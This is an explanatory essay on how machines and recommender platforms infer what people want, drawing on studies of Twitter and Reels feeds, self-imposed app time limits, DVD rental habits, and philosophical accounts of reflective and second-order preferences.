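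If a robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees her walk on the pavement, it will raise the probability to two-thirds if it assumes she is merely acting, but will be certain if it assumes she is teaching. The first assumption means the robot learns less than it could have if she was teaching, and the second makes it overconfident if she was only going to the shops.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as well when it misses the lessons of someone who is teaching as when it expects lessons from someone who is merely acting. This holds for any task, as long as the person and the robot want the same outcome. A robot that assumes people merely act is by definition the best possible partner for someone who does, so a robot that expects lessons can't do better with her. Someone who teaches adapts her behaviour to a robot that assumes she is merely acting, so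 the two of them do at least as well as they would if she didn't teach.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around small grids. Each grid had a goal worth ten points and tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Some participants played only for their own score. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn a bonus for the learner's points. The robot had to infer from the participants' moves which colours were safe.

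Expecting lessons from people who were merely playing gave worse results than expecting none from people who were teaching, as the proof predicted. Surprisingly, the robot that expected no lessons did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason seems to be that people who try to teach don't always do it in the way the teaching model predicts, and that model was the better description of only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected lessons fell to 90%, while the other robot was hardly affected. This drop is too small to explain the whole result with real people, so they must have departed from the model in other ways too.

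Milli and Dragan's evidence suggests that if Maya doesn't press "not interested" on the tractor clips, it's safer to treat this as only a weak hint that she likes them, since she may never have noticed the button. An app designed on the assumption that users are trying to teach it would give the missing press much more weight. It might infer that she approves of the clips because she would otherwise have pressed the button.

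### What Twitter users said about their feeds

A platform can also ask people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter, now X, showed its users with what those users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

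The researchers report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations moves a tweet from the middle of the range to above about 59% of the others.

| Outcome, as readers judged it | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
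| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for inferring what people want. Overall, users valued the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But they valued its choices of political tweets less than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so a machine that learned preferences from time spent would rank that feed higher, even for political tweets.

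The comparison has limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they may have grown tired while rating about twenty tweets in a row. The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. In a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, researchers altered the ranking and found no significant change in hostility between political camps up to three months later.

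In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from people's answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Almost all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When people were asked what they wanted, they chose a calmer feed with fewer opponents in it. They may have been avoiding abuse more than disagreement, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and a larger pool might have contained polite opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without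 hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side.

The answers also suggest that many participants were sincere. If they had mainly been trying to look open-minded, they would have claimed to want opposing views and to dislike attacks on their opponents, but their answers were less flattering than that.

### Interest, time well spent and coming back

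Facebook uses survey answers in a working system. In January 2026 its owner, Meta, described a model for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Each day, Meta asks people in a random selection of viewing sessions one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. It then trains the model to predict the answers for the videos and people it didn't ask about.

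All the figures are the company's own. When its earlier rules of thumb classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed in the survey 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, compared with 45.4% for the earlier rules.

Meta doesn't say how often a random video would have matched, but its other figures imply about 39%. The old rules were only nine percentage points better than choosing at random. Always answering "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, against 59.5% for the old rules. That is a poor result for a company with so much behavioural data, and it supports the case for asking users. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it selects still don't match.

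In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model improved the answers to the question Meta had trained it on. That is a fair test of whether the model works, but it doesn't show whether the question is a good one, because people can be interested in a video without valuing it. Maya could truthfully give a tractor clip five out of five at one in the morning and still wish the app had not shown it to her.

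*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta for the 2026 ICWSM conference, compares three questions and shows how much depends on the wording. The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. They tested whether adding the answers to the app's behavioural data improved predictions of who would come back the next day.

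| Question about a video | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| None, behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was it worth your time? | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question, about whether people expected to return, made a significant difference to the prediction. Its answers correlated at about 0.6 with the answers to each of the other two questions, so people who found a video worthwhile usually expected to return. But how worthwhile they found it added nothing further to the prediction.

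This is good evidence that people can predict their own behaviour. In a 14-day experiment, a feed that used the predicted answers also reduced "not interested" clicks by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.4%. Visits per user rose by just 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such a short test cannot establish long-run value to users, but they also present the method as a way to align a system with people's values, which the survey question does not support. Someone who can't stop watching, and knows it, will honestly answer "very likely". Her answer would help the app predict her habit without showing whether she wants to keep it.

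If a company chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict whether users return, the stated preferences it collects will largely repeat the revealed ones. "Was it worth your time?" may be a better question, depending on what the answers are for, but the company can't tell by testing how well they predict next-day return.

### Who answers, and how truthfully

Most users will also rarely see a survey question, because Meta collects only thousands of answers a day and the test alone covered over 10 million people. The Reels model therefore predicts each person's answer from existing estimates of what that person will click, like and watch. Unless the survey reaches Maya, the system infers her opinion from her behaviour and other people's answers. If people with similar viewing habits mostly say they enjoy what they watch, the system will predict that she does too.

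People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a thousand viewers enjoyed a clip, and 10% of those who enjoyed it answer the survey but only 2% of the others do. The company receives 50 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 83% of viewers enjoyed the clip.

Both Meta projects try to correct for this by giving more weight to answers from types of people who seldom respond. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to answer from characteristics such as age group, region and past activity. If young men answer half as often as everyone else, each young man who does answer counts double. That works only if the young men who answered resemble those who didn't. If those who didn't answer swiped the question away because the feed had annoyed them, the weighting will give extra weight to the opinions of young men who were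 less annoyed.

Flattering self-description is harder to measure. If an app asks Maya whether a documentary on glaciers matches her interests, she may say yes because she would like to be the kind of person who watches it. Her answer would be a wrong forecast of what she will watch, but it could truly express a meta-preference. A system that corrects her answer by checking whether she finishes the documentary will remove the aspiration along with the flattery. It would help to ask her separately whether she enjoyed the video, whether she is glad she watched it and whether she wants more like it tomorrow, but each extra question will probably reduce the number of people who answer.

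### Feeds ranked by values that people choose

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people to weight general values instead of judging each video. They built a feed that users could control by giving each of the 19 basic values in the later version of Schwartz's list a weight between −1 and 1. GPT-4o, a language model, rated how strongly each post on a user's X feed expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplied each rating by the user's weight for that value and added up the results. If Maya sets "caring" to 1 and "power" to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3 from those two values.

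In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's usual order and the other ranked by one of their top values. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People easily recognised feeds ranked by protecting nature, but did no better than chance with those ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

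In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved a single slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one. So people can steer a feed by their values, but they have trouble recognising the result when they adjust several values.

The weights people chose were somewhat related to the values they had reported in the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39 among the 47 people who could move every slider. A perfect match would not be desirable, since someone may care about tradition without wanting to read about it online. The order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to mean that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The figure is weaker evidence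 than it sounds, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation near zero with X's order. The sliders also only rearranged posts that X's engagement algorithm had already selected.

People can also recognise a feed without wanting to read it. Participants had to say which feed matched the chosen values, not which one they would rather read, and they earned a small bonus if they got every answer right. Maya could turn "caring" up to the maximum, correctly identify the resulting feed and still prefer the tractors.

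## When impulse drives the record

Maya may prefer the tractors only while they are in front of her. She watches another clip at midnight, then wishes at breakfast that she had gone to bed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed that a platform can make people like this worse off if it treats what they do as what they want. They assumed a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, so the harm they described does not depend on the pursuit of profit, which critics often blame for the faults of social media.

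They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

### A well-meaning platform that sees only session length

In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control over when she stops. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of her, while the reflective self thinks ahead. The model assumes that only the reflective self's utility counts as the user's own. Four quantities determine how a session goes.

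| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more | 1.5 |
| W | Value of spending the same time elsewhere | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more | 0.9 |
| p | Chance that an item triggers automatic continuation | Varies |

Each session has two parts. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. Maya watches one item for certain, a second with probability 0.9, a third with probability 0.81 and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) = 10 items. Each is worth v − W = 0.5 more to her than what she would otherwise be doing, so this part is worth 5. Impulse makes no difference here because she would have carried on without it.

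The second part begins when she has had enough. She can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue. If p is 0.8, she watches one extra item with probability 0.8, a second with probability 0.64 and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) = 4. These items give her nothing, and each costs her the 1 she could have had elsewhere. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

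Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly stronger pull | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

If p rises above 5/6, Maya stops using the app, because her reflective self decides whether to open it and knows that visits would leave her worse off on average. A platform that kept raising p would see her sessions grow longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

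The last two rows matter most for learning from records. Both sessions average 15 items, but one is worth nothing to Maya and the other is worth 7.5, so a platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart.

### When longer sessions are better

Videos that appeal to impulse are often good videos too. Suppose the average value of an item is 1.5 + p, so that value and pull rise together. Maya's utility then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to about 9.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. After that it falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.935, where sessions last about 24 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to about p = 0.68.

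Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Suppose Maya wants to fix a dripping tap. Two clear videos, with v = 4 and q = 0.5, might show her how, and the session would be worth 6 to her. A rambling series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 would keep her for ten videos but be worth only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that in their model the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user only if it has more pull on impulse than the best content, or if it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. If no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

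Showing more suggestions on the screen makes Maya more likely to find something she really wants, but also more likely to see something that tempts her impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 67%. In their simulations, the number of suggestions that produced the longest sessions tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user, although they also found a case where it was lower.

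### How a platform could tell the sessions apart

The most direct way is to ask. If the platform asked Maya how many videos she had wanted to watch, she would answer 10 on average after the first kind of 15-item session and 15 after the second. Subtracting her answer from 15 gives an estimate of the time she regrets, from which the platform can work out p. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, since a user who never opens the app has none. Surveys also produce far less data than logs. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out which kind of content the platform has, and relying on engagement only where it agrees with the answers.

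A platform could also ask people how satisfied they were and compare their answers with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. But this test can miss the problem. In the model, the later fall appears only if p is greater than q, and in Maya's worthless sessions p is 5/6 and q is 0.9. Her sessions of 15 items would be worth −0.9 on average, but those of 30 items would be worth +1.2, because she usually did want more when a session ran that long. The platform would see good ratings for very long sessions, even though the average session was worth nothing to her.

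The number of people who use the platform is another clue. Suppose Maya's neighbour enjoys the same videos but has slightly better things to do, so that W is 1.1 for him. The app is worth 4 to him when p is zero, but when p is 0.8 it is worth 4 − 4.4 = −0.4, and he stops using it. If the platform instead raised q to 14/15, the app would be worth 6 to him and he would stay. Longer sessions with fewer users are therefore a warning sign, which the platform would miss if it measured only the people who remained.

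The platform could also change the design and see what people do. A pause between videos gives the reflective self a chance to take over. If Maya still wants more, she will continue, but if only impulse was keeping her there, she may leave, so many departures right after pauses would suggest a high p. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip probably has more pull. But these inferences depend on an assumption about how pauses and autoplay affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot supply this assumption, which is an instance of the general problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

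Among other simplifications, the model draws every item from the same pool, however long the session has lasted, and assumes that what Maya watches today has no effect on what she will want tomorrow. It also assumes that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. This assumption is especially important because she quits when the app becomes bad for her only if she can tell that it has. Someone who underestimates p could keep visiting an app that leaves her worse off.

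### Films that people plan to watch

A log can show a conflict between planning and impulse if it records both what people planned and what they did. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, over four months in 2006. Customers made a ranked list of the films they wanted and could keep up to three at a time, with no late fees. Their lists recorded their plans, and the order in which they returned the films suggested which they had watched first.

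The researchers expected people to put off "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, in favour of "want" films, which offer mainly immediate pleasure. They had 145 people rate a sample of films on "should" and "want" scales. Of the rated films, 500 were also in the Quickflix catalogue, and the researchers used those ratings to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue, based on features such as genre and age. A wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, was the most extreme "should" film, while *Alien vs. Predator* was close to the "want" end.

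The effects were in the expected direction but small. The estimates imply that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of 17%. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% when it was less of one. The true difference may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and could no longer change which they watched first.

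Even so, most reversals must have had other causes, so a single documentary returned late is very weak evidence of temptation. Customers also varied a lot. Of the 3,915 who had rented enough films to analyse, only 55% tended to keep "should" films longer.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve impulse, is that people are seldom in the mood for a serious documentary but like to have one in the house for when they are. Milkman and colleagues argue that, if this were the reason, customers would have no cause to change as they gained experience. But the more films a customer had rented, the smaller the difference in how long they kept the two types. The researchers also asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had watched films out of order. Of these, 64.5% said that the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31.4% said that they were saving the other one for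 the right mood.

This makes temptation the more likely explanation, but experience could also have taught customers to predict their moods better. The people who said they were saving a documentary may have been right, or they may have been making excuses.

### When people can set their own limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to carry out their plans and measured how their behaviour changed. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override them.

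Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% of those with the limit-setting tool set limits that restricted their use and were still using them in the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. This is stronger evidence of a conflict than a remark to a friend, because a limit takes options away. Someone who expected to do what she wanted without a limit would have little reason to pay for one.

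The researchers also picked about a quarter of the participants at random, whether or not they had the tool, and paid them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So people's use depends partly on habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues left out of their model.

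The participants mostly predicted their own behaviour. Those who received neither the tool nor the bonus underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they had used the apps recently. This error was small but recurred in every survey. People may therefore be slow to give up an app that is bad for them, but it seems reasonable to assume that they roughly know how much they will use it.

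To estimate how much use was due to poor self-control, Allcott and colleagues modelled temptation as an extra pull, γ, that people feel in the moment but did not count when they planned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first minute of video is worth 10 cents to Maya and the value of each further minute falls by a cent every ten minutes. She plans to stop after 100 minutes, when another minute would be worth nothing. If γ is 4.5 cents a minute, she stops after 145 minutes, when another minute is worth −4.5 cents. The extra 45 minutes are 31% of her viewing.

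Allcott and colleagues estimated this same share for their participants, which came to 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they observed when people used the limits, because their model also includes habit. Using an app less today makes it less tempting tomorrow, so use would continue to fall after the limits came in. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions the experiment could not fully test, such as that habits fade at a constant rate. The 22-minute reduction may not be typical either, since the researchers guided people through setting their limits, and the participants were volunteers with Android phones in the first months of the pandemic.

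### What a limit can reveal

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, emphasises how much people differ. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. By the model's estimates, poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A machine that assumed everyone wanted 31% less would be wrong about a large share of them, overestimating the cut some wanted and underestimating it for others.

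The brief also distinguishes engaging features from addictive ones. Both keep people on an app for longer, but people want to allow themselves more time with an engaging feature and less with an addictive one. Time limits could therefore separate Maya's two 15-item sessions, since she might raise her limit if the app had become more interesting and lower it if the app had only become harder to leave. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction, which now also matters in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

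How people override a limit could also be informative. The researchers randomly varied what happened when participants with the tool reached their limit. Some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, someone who requests extra time that starts after a delay is choosing more calmly than someone who can have it immediately, so her request is better evidence that she really wants to continue. The researchers are still analysing how well the delays worked.

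People who use an app more than they would like may still be better off with it. In the invented example, Maya's first 100 minutes are worth $5.00 to her and the extra 45 cost her about $1.01, so she still gains about $3.99. The real estimates show a similar pattern. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control on social media costs users in the United States about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that individual platforms benefit their American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

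The effects on well-being were also modest. The bonus raised an overall score by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The smaller rise among people with the limits could have been due to chance, and neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. In a 2025 study that the brief cites, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related score.

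Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) studied people who use social media for a reason that has little to do with impulse. Participants valued social media when they considered only their own access, but the estimated benefit became negative once the researchers included the harm of being left out when everyone else is there. Someone in this position may prefer that a platform did not exist and still decide, after careful thought, to use it every day. A machine that took her record to mean she was glad to have the platform would be mistaken.

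### Recommending what people wish they wanted

If people can describe the habits they would like to have, a platform could base its recommendations on those habits. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta et al., 2023) tested this in an experiment with 6,488 participants. It compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal preferences, meaning what they wished they preferred. People clicked on somewhat fewer of the recommendations based on ideal preferences, but they felt better off, considered their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

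A platform that judged the two systems by clicks alone would have chosen the one that left people feeling worse off. But the evidence that people felt better off with the other system is self-reported, and they may approve of an evening of serious articles partly because they think they ought to. A harder test is whether they would feel the same after months of such recommendations. They might not, since the Quickflix customers chose their own documentaries and then left them on the shelf.

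### The case for trusting engagement

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the case for engagement data through an invented argument between executives at a technology company. One of them, Randy, says that if people didn't like cat videos they would stop watching them, and that nobody at the company is entitled to decide that poetry would be better for them. He says that people don't want to live like saints and that "sometimes people just want to indulge".

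Much of Randy's view is right. An hour of silly videos can be what someone needs after a hard day, and she may have looked forward to it since lunch. People want some indulgence of this sort even on reflection, so a system that treated all light entertainment as a lapse would also be mistaken. Two findings support this view. Of the participants, 42% did not want to change their phone use, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, although not for political tweets.

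Randy's argument is weaker where he assumes people would stop doing what they don't like. The participants who paid for time limits did so because they expected not to stop. His partial answer is to occasionally ask people, while they are using the service, whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. He assumes an addicted person would say no, but someone acting on an impulse may sincerely say yes and change her mind an hour later.

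His colleague Harald would therefore have people look back and rate how well their actions matched how they would like to live. The company would then try to minimise regret. Lyngs and colleagues have another character, Nichola, point out that regret is an imperfect guide too, because people who regret one choice might have regretted the alternative even more. Someone with no regrets may also be unaware of what she missed.

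The timing of the question can also distort the answer. At midnight, hyperbolic discounting makes Maya undervalue her sleep. At breakfast she is tired and the pleasure is over, so she may undervalue her enjoyment of the evening. If the platform asks only at breakfast, it may replace one bias with the opposite one.

One way to check is to ask Maya about the early nights as well. If she regrets her evenings with the app but is always glad when she went straight to bed, her regret is good evidence that she would rather sleep. But if she also wishes after an early night that she had taken an hour for herself, she has regrets either way, and they are little help in deciding which evening was better.

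## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Suppose Maya wants to watch another video at midnight but wishes at breakfast that she had slept. More data would describe both preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't settle which one a machine should serve. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding, which give different answers in Maya's case.

### Counting only what no choice contradicts

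The most cautious rule treats choice as the guide to what is good for a person, but gives no verdict where her choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write "x P* y" when x is better for someone than y, and define it like this:

x P* y if she never chooses y in any relevant situation where both x and y are available

A choice situation consists of the options and the "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the order of items on a menu. These conditions may affect what a person chooses, but someone choosing on her behalf would not count them as part of what she gets.

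Under the rule, neither the app nor sleep counts as better for Maya, because she chose the app on seven nights and sleep on three when both were available. The rule can still settle easier questions. If she never picks a version of the app with an advertisement before every clip when she could have one without, the version without counts as better for her.

Maya would never contradict herself if "the app, chosen at noon" and "the app, chosen at 11.40" counted as different options. But a machine choosing for her would then face another option, "the app, chosen by the machine", and none of her own choices would be a guide to that. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition and accept the conflict. Her choices can't show which of them to trust. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it at a safe distance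 from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she can only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is in front of her.

The rule has two attractive properties. First, it never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked the app above sleep, sleep above a novel and the novel above the app, Maya could choose none of the three when all were available, but she has to choose one. Second, it ranks the most pairs of options of any rule that never overrules a choice.

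The drawback is that a single exception cancels a ranking. If Maya slept on 999 nights and opened the app on one, the rule would still rank neither option above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule comes close to ordinary revealed preference when people always choose something close to the best option. The Boltzmann model does not meet this condition, because it gives even terrible options some chance of being chosen. The rule would therefore rank almost nothing if it were applied directly to a long log of such noisy choices.

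### Discarding suspect choices

Leaving some choices out reduces the contradictions, so the rule can rank more options. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something or wrongly predicted the consequences. When American visitors to Britain look left, step into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right, nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that, in addiction, cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance, are a better guide.

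Suppose tests showed that at 11.40 Maya expects to watch for ten minutes and then watches for ninety. She thought she was giving up ten minutes of sleep, so her choice is not evidence that she prefers ninety minutes of video. Once that choice is discarded, the rule ranks sleep above the app if all her remaining choices, including the time limits she sets at noon, favour sleep. By this standard, a strong craving justifies discarding a choice only if it distorts her view of the options, although Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that impairments which stop people from carrying out their plans may matter too. Any standard for how much evidence is enough to show a mistake is a normative assumption.

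Following the majority of Maya's choices would be simpler, but the result depends on what the machine counts. Her choices favour the app by seven to three. If the machine instead asked her every hour from breakfast onwards what she should do that night, her answers might favour sleep by fifteen to one. She may also decide best in the rarer situation. Perhaps on the three nights she went to bed early, her phone was in another room and she could think.

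Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only plans that a person settles completely at one moment, and ignoring those she makes step by step. For someone spreading a budget over time, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the start. Her later selves may judge the past differently, but no choice could reveal their objection because nobody can choose her own past. This rule would give priority to Maya's earliest preferences because her later objections can't be observed, which seems a weak reason to favour them.

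### What she would want on reflection

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Philosophers have tried to define these informed preferences more exactly.

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Each time Maya reached for her phone to watch a video at night, she would picture the next day's meeting after five hours' sleep. If she still wanted to watch after many such evenings, Brandt would count her desire as rational.

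Another difficulty is that a fully informed Maya would already know how every video ends and might not want to watch any of them, but this is no reason for the real Maya to give them up. In 1986, Peter Railton addressed this by asking what the informed person would want her actual self to want in her actual circumstances. An informed Maya might well recommend watching one video and then going to bed.

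Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should follow our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wished we were. The AI would act on these wishes only where they converged.

A machine would have to estimate these preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends models that assume people decide as well as their limited time and attention allow. These models give more weight to decisions made after longer thought, so a time limit that Maya spent ten minutes setting would count for more than a tap at 11.40. In Lyngs and colleagues' invented argument, Nichola suggests learning from similar users with more life experience. If people like Maya mostly come to regret their late nights, the app could assume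 that she will too. But their regret may come from a change in their lives, such as having children, rather than from a lesson that would apply to her.

A more basic objection is that reflection may not lead to a single answer. Suppose Maya first reads about the effects of poor sleep. She starts going to bed early, feels better and loses interest in the videos. Now suppose she instead first thinks about how few hours of the day are her own. She decides to protect her hour with the app, gets used to being a little tired and never regrets it. In both cases she ends up knowing the same facts, reasons carefully and approves of the result. The people who changed their minds about the Allais paradox after hearing an argument show that this can happen. David Velleman objected to Brandt's test on similar grounds in 1988, arguing that the same fact can be represented in many ways, which may affect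 a person's desires differently.

One reply is to count only the conclusions that a person would reach by every reasonable route of reflection. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition, and it amounts to applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule to imagined reflections instead of actual choices. It shares that rule's weakness, because it gives no answer when the routes lead to different conclusions. Any other reply requires a way to choose the right route, and the facts the person learns while reflecting can't settle which one is right.

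*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people may also change without becoming better informed, such as by practising an art in order to appreciate it or adopting a new way of life. If Maya takes up film-making and starts to care about how those late-night clips are edited, her new preferences are no better informed about the value of sleep than her old ones. A machine that looks for her informed preferences would still have to choose between the old and the new.

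### What she wants to want

In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to quit instead. The other is happy with his craving and would want it back if it faded. Records of their behaviour could be identical. Frankfurt explains the difference between the two by saying that people have desires about their desires, including "second-order volitions", in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

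On this view, the weight of Maya's remark to her friend depends on whether she wants her desire for sleep to win. If she does, she acted against the desire she identifies with on the seven nights she used the app. If she only thinks it might be nice to be an early riser, she has no such volition, and the remark should count for little.

The meta-preferences that Russell described to Quanta Magazine are about how a person's preferences change. Maya might be glad if joining a choir made her lose interest in tractor clips, but object if the app caused the same change by secretly showing her dull ones. Her preferences would end up the same either way, so a machine would need to know what she thinks of the process as well as the outcome.

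The obvious objection to requiring a higher desire's approval is that the higher desire seems to need approval too, which leads to a regress. Maya may want to want sleep, and also wish she cared less about being sensible. Gary Watson argued in 1975 that desires about desires are just more desires, with no special authority. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about choices. Maya could choose whether her noon or midnight decision should prevail, but she would have to choose at a particular time, and someone could then ask whether that was the right time. They see no logical place to stop, and no guarantee that the different levels would agree.

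Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively. In a later essay he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked her arithmetic could always check it again, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, if Maya has thought about her evenings and sees no reason to reconsider, it doesn't matter that she could also ask what she thinks of that conclusion.

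This explains how reflection can stop without being arbitrary, but it does not show that it stops in a good place. A gay man who grew up in a hostile community may wholeheartedly want not to desire men, and a machine that favoured this meta-preference over his desires would seriously harm him. People often take their ideals from those around them, and an ideal can be mistaken in the same ways as an impulse.

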